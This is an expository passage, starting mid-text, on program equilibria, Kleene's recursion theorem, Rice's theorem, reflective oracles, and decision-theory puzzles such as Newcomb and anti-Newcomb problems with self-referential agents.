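    if random() < 0.1: return 1
    return universal(x, text)
```

When two of these programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. At each level, the program has a one in ten chance of stopping and returning 1. Every level above then also returns 1, so both players always cooperate.

The chain has exactly n levels, counting the first, with probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.1. The average is 1/0.1 = 10 levels, and the probability of more than 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent. A smaller ε makes the chains longer, with an average of 100 levels when ε = 0.01.

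A program that always defects can exploit the early exit a little. It gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, which is still less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation remains the best reply as long as ε is at most 1/2.

A program that simulates its opponent can also cooperate with one that searches for proofs. Suppose this simulating program meets FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. The simulating program cooperates whenever FairBot does, either by copying FairBot's move or by stopping early and cooperating. So a proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the simulating program would then cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Oesterheld shows that FairBot, PrudentBot (adjusted to tolerate a small ε), the simulating program and a fourth, proof-based program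 all cooperate with one another. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the method breaks down with three players. If each program runs both of its opponents, then with ε = 0.1 each run starts 1.8 new runs on average. A run finishes if it stops at once or if both of the runs it starts finish, so the probability h that it finishes satisfies h = 0.1 + 0.9h². The relevant solution is h = 1/9, so eight runs out of nine go on forever.

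Cooper and colleagues repair this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs the other programs on shortened versions of the sequence, which gives them smaller counts. The simulations therefore nest no deeper than the first count, which averages 9 when ε = 0.1. Without a shared source of randomness, simulation-based programs cannot achieve everything that programs like CliqueBot can.

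### Recognising programs that behave alike

CliqueBot would be less fragile if it cooperated with every program that behaves the same way, whatever its text. Rice's theorem rules this out. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can always halt and correctly report which programs have it.

The proof from Kleene's theorem takes three steps:

1. Suppose that D is such a program. Let f(e, x) be φ_b(x) if D reports that program e has the property, and φ_a(x) if D reports that it doesn't.
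2. This f is computable, so there is a z with φ_z(x) = f(z, x).
3. If D reports that z has the property, z behaves like b, which lacks it. If D reports that z lacks the property, z behaves like a, which has it. Either way, D is wrong about z.

Carneiro (2018), in *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, checked a proof of the theorem in Lean, starting from Rogers's fixed-point theorem.

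Now let the property be "behaves as this agent does", with the agent itself as a and any program that behaves differently as b. If the agent contains a test `same` for programs that behave alike, the z in the proof is a program that `same` misclassifies. z runs `same` on its own code, then behaves like b if the test accepts it and exactly like the agent if the test rejects it.

A weaker test can still be useful. For example, it could accept two programs if their texts are the same apart from comments and variable names. Such a test never wrongly accepts a pair, but it must miss infinitely many pairs that behave alike. If it missed only finitely many, we could add those to it as a list, and the improved test would contradict Rice's theorem.

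This is why no agent can reliably find all its rewritten copies in a world program. FairBot avoids this problem because it only has to determine what its opponent does on one input, and it defects if it can't. It still sometimes defects against a program that would have cooperated.

The proof of Rice's theorem uses D, a and b as subroutines and doesn't need a universal interpreter. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* lists its requirements as running a or b, choosing between them, and Kleene's theorem. So the argument also works in a language where every program halts, if that language has tests and a substitution function. No program in the language can decide such a property for all the programs in it, but a program in a stronger language sometimes can. For example, if the agents take no input and always halt, a Python program can find out what they do by running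 them.

### The predictor that must fail

A predictor takes an agent's code and forecasts its action. If a predictor P always halts and outputs 1 or 2, then P is wrong about some agent that halts.

The proof follows the earlier one about programs that report whether a machine accepts its input. By Kleene's theorem there is a z with φ_z() = 3 − φ_P(z), which does the opposite of what P forecasts. Since P always halts, so does z. If the variable `predictor` holds the code of P, the task for `build` is one line:

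```python
def main(): return 3 - universal(predictor, text)
```

The earlier opposer ran itself and never halted. This agent runs a different program, one that is certain to answer, so it always acts.

The theorem doesn't apply to a predictor that simply runs the agent, because such a predictor doesn't always halt. Any forecast it makes is correct, but it never makes one for this agent, because it runs the agent, which runs the predictor, and so on without end.

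The theorem provides a separate agent for each predictor, and no agent defeats them all. Once we know that z outputs 1, for example, we can add a line to P that forecasts 1 for z's exact text. The new predictor P′ is right about z, because z still runs the old P. But the theorem also provides an agent that runs P′, and P′ is wrong about that agent.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent that contradicts the predictor gets one of two payoffs:

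```
forecast   action   closed box     payoff
1          2        $1,000,000     $1,001,000
2          1        $0             $0
```

These are the two outcomes that can't occur when the world program makes its forecast by running the agent. Which of them the agent gets depends on how the predictor treats hard cases. For example, suppose the predictor runs the agent for a million steps and then gives up and forecasts 2. The agent runs the predictor, so it can't finish before the predictor gives up. The forecast is therefore 2, the agent takes only the closed box, and the box is empty. If the predictor forecasts 1 when it gives up, the agent gets $1,001,000. The plain agent `return 1` gets $1,000,000 in both cases. (In the anti-Newcomb problem, which comes later, it is the world that is contrary.)

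### Who has more time

A predictor can be right about every agent if agents have a time limit and the predictor has more time. Suppose that the world stops every agent after T steps, and that an agent that hasn't answered by then takes both boxes. The predictor can run any agent for T steps and report the agent's answer, or report that it takes both boxes if there is none, so it always halts with a correct prediction.

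The agent that tries to contradict the predictor runs out of time. Running the predictor on the agent's own code takes more than T steps, so the agent ends up with both boxes, as forecast, and gets $1,000. A cleverer agent can't do better by finding a shortcut to the forecast. If it could work out the forecast within T steps and then do the opposite, the predictor would be wrong about it, but we have just seen that the predictor is right about every agent.

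If the agent has enough time to run the predictor and then act, it can always do the opposite of what the predictor predicts. So whether accurate prediction is possible depends on whether the agent can finish the predictor's calculation, even if both programs have each other's complete code.

Two deterministic players can't always both predict each other correctly and choose the best reply. Fallenstein and colleagues discuss Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that correctly predict each other and then choose the winning reply. This is impossible, because whatever they choose, one of them loses and would have won by choosing differently. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who argued that a machine can predict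 its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game. Giving both players an oracle for the halting problem doesn't help, because the oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs but can't in general answer questions about programs that use it.

### Forecasts as probabilities

So far the predictor has had to name an action. Suppose instead that it announces a probability p that the agent will output 1, and that the agent can randomize. If the agent responds by outputting 1 with probability 1 − p, the forecast is correct when p = 1 − p, so the predictor should announce 1/2.

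A predictor can also give a correct probability forecast for any agent that responds continuously to the forecast. Let g(p) be the probability that the agent outputs 1 when the forecast is p. At p = 0, g(p) is at least p, and at p = 1 it is at most p. Because g is continuous, g(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1, and the predictor can announce that value. For an agent with g(p) = 1 − p², the value is about 0.618.

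An agent that can read the exact forecast can still defeat a predictor that gives probabilities, if the agent's behavior changes abruptly at some value of the forecast. Let p be the forecast probability that the agent outputs 1, and suppose the agent outputs 1 if p is less than 1/2, and 2 otherwise. The actual probability of outputting 1 is then 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 when p is 1/2 or more, so no forecast is correct.

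### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues solve this by never revealing the exact number. They define a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The machines output 0 or 1, can flip coins, and can put questions to the same oracle, including questions about themselves. For a machine that is certain to halt, the oracle follows three rules:

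- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of yes.

The "liar" machine in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) queries an oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The paper uses Kleene's theorem to give the machine its own description. If the machine's probability of outputting 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would always return yes and the machine would never output 1. If the probability were below 1/2, the oracle would always return no and the machine would always output 1. So the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle must return yes half the time.

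The liar can also play Newcomb's problem, where it outputs 1 to take only the closed box and 0 to take both. The predictor asks the oracle the same question as the liar and fills the closed box if the answer is yes. The oracle's answers to the liar and the predictor are independent, so all four combinations of forecast and choice are equally likely, and the average payoff is $500,500. The forecast of 1/2 is correct as a probability, but the predictor is wrong about whether to fill the box half the time.

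A machine that repeats the oracle's answer instead of reversing it has three consistent probabilities: 0, 1/2 and 1. Different reflective oracles can give different ones. As in the coordination game, the rules allow several fixed points, and something outside the rules has to select one.

### What the oracle can do

Reflective oracles exist, but no program can compute one. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) argue roughly as follows. Suppose a program could compute, to within 1/3, how likely the oracle is to answer yes to a given question. A machine could then compute this figure for the question about its own output, without asking the oracle, and output the opposite. The machine makes no random choices, so its output is certain, and the oracle's answer must be certain too. An error of 1/3 is too small to confuse yes with no, so the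 machine contradicts the oracle, which is impossible.

They also show that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's true answering probabilities, but we can never be sure how close a guess is. It follows that a reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem. The oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs, but if a machine might not halt, the oracle can assign the probability of not halting to 0, to 1, or partly to each. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states the condition that the oracle acts as if the probability of 1 were some q, which is at least the real probability of 1 and at most one minus the real probability of 0. For a machine that never halts, q can be any number from 0 to 1.

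Agents can use such an oracle to choose actions. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1) / 2

where u measures how good a result is, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is more than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the better result on average. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. In a world that pays $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, we could set u to 1 and 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20.

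If the world contains other agents of the same type, they never run one another forever, because each asks the oracle only one question. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time.

These agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma despite their consistent forecasts, even against exact copies, because W_A changes only the agent's own action and not the other player's. In Newcomb's problem they take both boxes for the same reason, the predictor foresees it, and they get $1,000. FairBot, which has no oracle, does better against its copy because the two cooperate.

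Later work uses reflective oracles for agents that learn about each other over time. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of strategies that its opponents might follow. If the opponents are equally sophisticated, that set should include the best strategies for agents who start with the same set. For a long time, researchers knew only small sets of this kind. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to construct a set of this kind that also contains every computable strategy. Kusum studies a predictor that belongs to the class of processes it predicts and does nearly as well as any other member of the class in the long run.

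A real predictor could run the program that approximates the oracle and stop after a fixed number of guesses. But this predictor always halts, so some agent can run the predictor on its own code and do the opposite of what it predicts.

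## Are cyclic decision equations unavoidable?

Several of the agents so far have had their own action on both sides of an equation. The copier does whatever it finds itself doing, the box-taking agent acts if it can prove that it acts, and two FairBots each look for a proof about the other. It is tempting to conclude that any agent clever enough to understand a world that contains it must face such an equation. The argument has four premises:

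1. The agent is a program in a language that has a substitution function.
2. Its rule for choosing an action takes a description of the world.
3. That description includes something that computes the agent's output, such as the agent itself, a copy or a predictor.
4. The rule uses what it infers about that output.

The action A then depends on what the agent infers about A, which we can write as A = F(A).

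Premise 1 covers real AI systems if we define an agent as broadly as Moser and colleagues do. They count any executable package, such as a trained model's saved weights and the code that runs them, as an agent and treat it as a program with a code number. This lets us apply the theorems to such a system but doesn't show that the system computes with its own code.

It is easy to write agents that violate the other premises. The agent `def main(): return 1` uses no description of the world. An agent that goes left if its code has an even number of characters does examine itself, but it infers nothing about its output.

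Premise 4 is also ambiguous, because an agent might use either the actual value of A or what a theory proves about A. If it uses the actual value, as the copier tries to, then A = F(A) is an ordinary equation between values and may have one solution, several or none. If it uses what the theory proves, and every mention of A is inside a □, then all solutions are provably equivalent.

But an agent might instead substitute 1 for its output, work out the payoff, do the same with 2, and choose the action with the higher payoff. This rule never uses the actual value of A. The Newcomb agent that reconstructs its world works this way, so its decision isn't cyclic, even though it computes its own code and finds its copies.

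### Newcomb's problem as equations

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a copy of the agent. Let D be the output of the decision program they share, C the copy's forecast, A the agent's action, B the amount in the closed box, and U the payoff:

```
D = the action the rule picks, using what it infers about D
C = D
A = D
B = 1,000,000 if C = 1, and 0 if C = 2
U = B if A = 1, and B + 1,000 if A = 2
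```

To find out what an action would lead to, we can intervene on A by replacing the equation A = D with a constant. The payoff is then B for action 1 and B + 1,000 for action 2, so action 2 looks better by $1,000.

This settles nothing about the copy, because the equation C = D and the cyclic equation for D both remain. In Newcomb's problem the agent can ignore them, since action 2 gains $1,000 more than action 1 whatever C is. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects, so it takes both boxes.

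In other problems, deleting the equation for A does not remove the cycle, because the agent's best action depends on the copy's. Suppose the agent plays the anti-coordination game against a copy, so that U is 1 if A and C differ and 0 if they match. If we set A by hand, the best action is the one the copy doesn't take. To find it, the agent needs C, but C equals D, the action it is trying to pick. Its rule becomes D = 3 − D, which neither action satisfies.

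We could instead set D by hand, which deletes the cyclic equation and keeps both C = D and A = D. In Newcomb's problem, D = 1 then yields $1,000,000 and D = 2 yields $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes as a general rule that an agent should ask which output of its decision function, rather than which physical act, would have the best results. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both.

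Some self-reference remains, because the agent's model needs a variable for the output of the function that takes this same model as input. The variable's name therefore depends on the model that contains it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this harmless and cite Kleene's second recursion theorem. The agent can name its output without knowing the output's value.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) makes a similar point about an agent defined by A() = UDT(E, A), where the updateless rule UDT receives the code of the environment E and of the agent A. Quining turns this seemingly circular definition into an ordinary program.

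The difficult part is the equation C = D, because someone has to supply it. Yudkowsky and Soares give their agent a graph of everything that depends on its decision function, and say that working out such a graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent if the opponent's code were disguised or written in another programming language.

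Exact copies are the easier case. Soares and Fallenstein also consider a prisoner's dilemma opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns 1.6 on average and defecting earns 1.4. But the agent can work this out only if its graph represents the opponent's partial dependence on the agent, and nobody knows how to derive such graphs in general.

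Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, measures how strongly a predictor responds to an agent's way of deciding. Suppose a policy-maker chooses which decision theory everyone follows in Newcomb's problem. Under causal decision theory, people take both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that is the best news, they take only the closed box, provided the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box forecast rises if everyone follows the causal theory rather than the evidential one. Sjölander shows, under some simplifying assumptions, that the causal theory earns more only if Δ is less than the open box's amount divided by the closed box's.

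With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the limit is one in a thousand. A predictor that runs a copy has Δ = 1, so taking only the closed box earns far more. A predictor that uses only people's age, sex and education has Δ = 0, because its forecasts would be the same whichever theory the policy-maker chose.

### Dependence has to be inferred

These equations have a variable for the action, but the finished programs don't. To show why this matters, Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* gives the world program a parameter for the action. With the box names used earlier, it looks like this:

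```python
def world3(action):
    closed_box = 0 if forecast() == 2 else 1000000
    open_box = 1000 if action == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
```

`world3(agent())` returns the same payoff as the earlier world program with an unlabelled copy. But because `action` is a parameter, we may assume it is the only thing the agent controls. `world3(2)` is always $1,000 more than `world3(1)`, so we would then conclude that the agent should return 2, as when we set A by hand. Nesov calls this mistake "explicit dependence bias". We can avoid it by substituting the agent's code for the parameter, ignoring where we put it, and working out from the complete program what depends on the agent.

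The agent can do this by proving what each action implies about the payoff, as Slepnev's 2010 agent does. It must prove that `forecast()` and `agent()` have the same output, but it doesn't need to know what that output is.

Nesov also explains how an agent can control something whose value is already determined. The agent usually can't infer whether `agent()==1` is true, but its choice makes that statement true or false, along with whatever follows from the choice, including the forecast. Nesov calls this *ambient control*, because the agent starts without a given location in the world and has to find the places its decision affects.

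Demski and Garrabrant point out that this looks much easier from outside, where we can put one agent after another into a decision problem and compare the payoffs. To do so, we must already have separated the agent from the rest of the world, with a place left for the agent, which they call "most of the work". An agent inside the world can't observe how the payoff depends on its action.

So even if the world contains a copy of the agent, the agent may not find it. The earlier agent overlooked a rewritten copy of itself and took both boxes. Its reasoning about the boxes had no cycle, but the mistake cost it $999,000.

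### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

The claim that cyclic decision equations are unavoidable might mean only that some agents have them. Kleene's theorem proves this, because it implies that a designer can give an agent any computable rule that uses the agent's own code, including a search for proofs about the agent's output. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will produce an action, since some of these agents never halt.

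The theorem also proves the stronger claim that we can't exclude such agents by banning a keyword like `self`, or an instruction like GetSelf that gives a program its own code. A program can still compute its own code by ordinary operations on text. An effective ban would have to stop the language from building values into programs or from combining programs. We couldn't identify these agents by their output either, because `return 1` has the same output as a program that finds a proof that it returns 1 and then returns 1.

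The theorems don't prove the strongest claim, that every capable agent faces a cyclic decision equation, and there is a simple argument against it. For any agent that receives no input and halts, some other program returns the same action without reasoning. If the world's payoff depends only on what the agent and its copies do, and not on their code, replacing them all with that program leaves the payoff unchanged. So an agent never needs a cyclic equation to do well in one particular world of this kind.

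A table of actions extends the argument to any finite list of worlds. An agent that faces worlds its programmer never considered can't rely on a table and has to work out what to do. It may still be able to do this by trying each action as a constant, without using the actual value of its output.

Some capable systems also leave themselves out of their models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls the standard theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, *decoupled*, meaning that the theory treats the agent's way of acting as separate from the world. The paper attributes major gains in mathematics and programming to large-scale pretraining combined with single-agent reinforcement learning.

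The paper argues that this approach is not enough in a world of other learning agents. They form beliefs about the agent and act on those beliefs, so the agent has to take itself into account to predict them accurately. This is a good reason to expect self-prediction in agents that negotiate or compete with similar agents. But the argument depends on what such agents need to predict, and its conclusion doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem. *Fixed Point Discussion* makes the more modest claim that quines provide a basic explanation of why an agent's reasoning about itself "might make sense at all".

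### Where the cycle is

A running program has no loop in time, because no step waits for a later one. In the Newcomb program, the copy makes its forecast and stops, the world fills the closed box, and then the agent chooses. The copy and the agent both run from a text that was complete before either started. The equation A = F(A) is therefore a condition that the agent's action has to satisfy, not a list of steps that the agent carries out.

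Sjölander discusses a similar puzzle about evidential decision theory, which picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent takes it. This has a "touch of circularity", because the expectation seems to presuppose that people's actions are already determined. Sjölander replies that the agent's model exists before the action and helps to cause it, and that reality may turn out to match the model once everyone has acted.

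This reply removes the loop in time but doesn't guarantee that the prediction matches the action. Suppose an agent plays the anti-coordination game against a copy, and its model predicts that the copy will play 1. Both then play 2, because the copy uses the same model. If the model predicts 2, both play 1. Either prediction is wrong. The cyclic equation appears when we also require the model to be correct, which Sjölander states as a separate assumption.

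Another objection to the argument's use of Kleene's theorem is that the theorem gives a program its own code, but premise 4 is about the program's output. The objection is sound, since an agent can have its complete code without inferring what it will do. To satisfy premise 4, the designer has to add something else, such as a simulation or a proof search. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the theorem to supply the output, because their agent compares hypothetical outputs and doesn't have to know the actual one before it chooses.

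A designer can't rule out cyclic equations just by using a language in which every program halts. Agents in such a language usually can't simulate themselves, but if the language has tests and bounded loops, they can still search all proofs up to a fixed length. Slepnev's program needs only this kind of search, since it returns 1 because it finds a proof that it returns 1.

The predictor may also use a stronger language than the agent and run the agent. The agent's world then contains a correct forecast, even if the agent can't run the predictor. Restricting the agent's language removes one way of using the forecast but leaves it in the world.

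### People and neural networks

People can't read their own source code, and language models don't normally have access to theirs. Zhang and colleagues say that Kleene's theorem proves that some programs simulate themselves. It doesn't show that any current language model is such a program.

Besides the model itself, an agent built around a language model includes ordinary code for using tools, storing information and calling the model. Kleene's recursion theorem applies directly to that code. Gödel Agent, for example, can rewrite this part of itself, but not the model that the code calls.

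A model alone consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. It has far too many weights to fit into the text it can read at one time. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can access and control their own weights.

Saved weights are a file, and a program can copy a file, compare it with another or run it without reading it all at once, so the size of the weights is not a barrier in principle. An agent with access to its weights could check whether a predictor uses exactly the same ones, much as CliqueBot compares texts. It would be much harder to work out from the weights what the model will decide.

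The evidence on whether models can predict their own behaviour is mixed. In a 2025 experiment reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour did, which suggests that the first model had information the second lacked. But Song and colleagues tested 21 models on questions about language and found no sign that models have special access to their own workings. A model's answers matched its own internal probabilities only as well as expected given how similar the models are to each other.

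A cyclic equation can arise without exact access to code. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* learn to predict their own actions just as they learn to predict the rest of the world. An agent may also notice that another agent resembles it, perhaps because both came from the same base model or independently found similar solutions to a task. Its own choice is then evidence about the other agent's choice.

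In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, such an agent expects the copy to do whatever it does, and can cooperate for that reason. Its action depends on a prediction that changes with its action, but the agent doesn't need a quine.

People can be in the same position. Someone who expects to abandon a diet may decide not to start one, based on that prediction of their own behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people also have some ability to notice when others are predicting them, and to consider how their actions bear on those predictions. So lack of access to code limits what we can conclude from Kleene's theorem, but it doesn't rule out cyclic decisions.

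### Locating oneself by origin

An agent that knows its own code still has to decide which parts of the world count as itself. *Identity and quining in UDT*, a LessWrong post, argues that looking for matching code is a poor way to decide. People who build a robot know where its program is running, so they have little reason to let the program identify with something else that happens to have the same code.

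The post illustrates this with the *anti-Newcomb problem*. The predictor fills the closed box as usual, but instead of running the player, it runs a fixed program that follows UDT. Let `REFERENCE` be the code of that program:

```python
def world():
    closed_box = 0 if universal(REFERENCE) == 2 else 1000000
    open_box = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
```

If the player has the same code as the reference program, this is the ordinary Newcomb problem. The player returns 1 and gets $1,000,000. But a player that simply returns 2 gets $1,001,000, because the reference program still returns 1 and the closed box is full. The post concludes that a UDT agent would choose to change its own code if it had the chance.

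The proposed solution is for an agent to identify itself by its origin. A *precursor* is a program that outputs the agent, called its *successor*. The precursor can represent a human programmer or an earlier version of the agent. The successor computes what would happen if its precursor had output a program that acts in a particular way. This requires a description of the precursor but not the successor's own code, so the successor doesn't need quining. In the example, the precursor doesn't affect the reference program, so the successor takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

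However, according to the post, self-reference can return if the reference program also uses the precursor rule. A successor with enough computing power may suspect that its precursor produced an agent that reasons the same way. Its choice then becomes correlated with the reference program's choice, and in some cases the successor takes only the closed box, which is described in the post as a mistake.

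The post proposes several repairs. The successor could imagine that the precursor produced a table listing an action for every input, since a table doesn't reason. But tables for long inputs would be impossibly large. If the successor considers programs instead, it may run forever, because the best program could be one that follows this same rule. The post adds a time limit to prevent this. To avoid planning for every possible input, it also considers a rule that looks only at the input the agent has received, but this rule fails on many problems. The final version brings back quining to try to fix this.

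In the comments on the post, Manfred argued that the anti-Newcomb problem shows only that every decision rule does badly somewhere, since a predictor can always target a particular rule. Another commenter, KnaveOfAllTrades, imagined a world that destroys any computer running a given algorithm. The post's author replied that the penalty in such a world depends on the algorithm itself, while the payoff in the anti-Newcomb problem depends only on which boxes the player takes.

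Manfred and the author also disagreed about a version in which both the reference program and the player follow the correct decision theory, whatever that is. These are the possible payoffs:

```
reference program   player   payoff
1                   1        $1,000,000
1                   2        $1,001,000
2                   1        $0
2                   2        $1,000
```

The author expected both to return 2, which gives the player $1,000. A precursor can't change the reference program, and whatever that program does, a player that returns 2 earns $1,000 more than one that returns 1. Manfred thought the correct theory should return 1, because the reference program would then also return 1 and the player would get $1,000,000.

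Manfred described this as the difference between finding a fixed point and finding a maximum. The author looks for an action that is a best reply when the reference program takes it too, and only action 2 qualifies. Manfred compares the two cases in which both programs do the same thing and chooses the one with the higher payoff. This repeats the original disagreement about Newcomb's problem, except that it is now about which program to build, and the recursion theorems don't settle it.

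Wei Dai raised a further difficulty. If the successor has more computing power than its precursor, it can run the precursor to find out what it produced. It would then have to work out what would happen if the precursor had produced something else, even though it has already computed that it didn't. The author suggested answering this question using only as much computing power as the precursor had.

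Another commenter objected that agents which identify themselves by origin would no longer cooperate with copies. The author replied that they would still cooperate if their precursors were alike, because what one precursor produces determines what the other produces, but that they might not cooperate with a copy that arose by coincidence. The author didn't consider this a flaw, because the precursor's decision would have no connection to that copy, and even a precursor that followed UDT wouldn't build a UDT agent in that situation.
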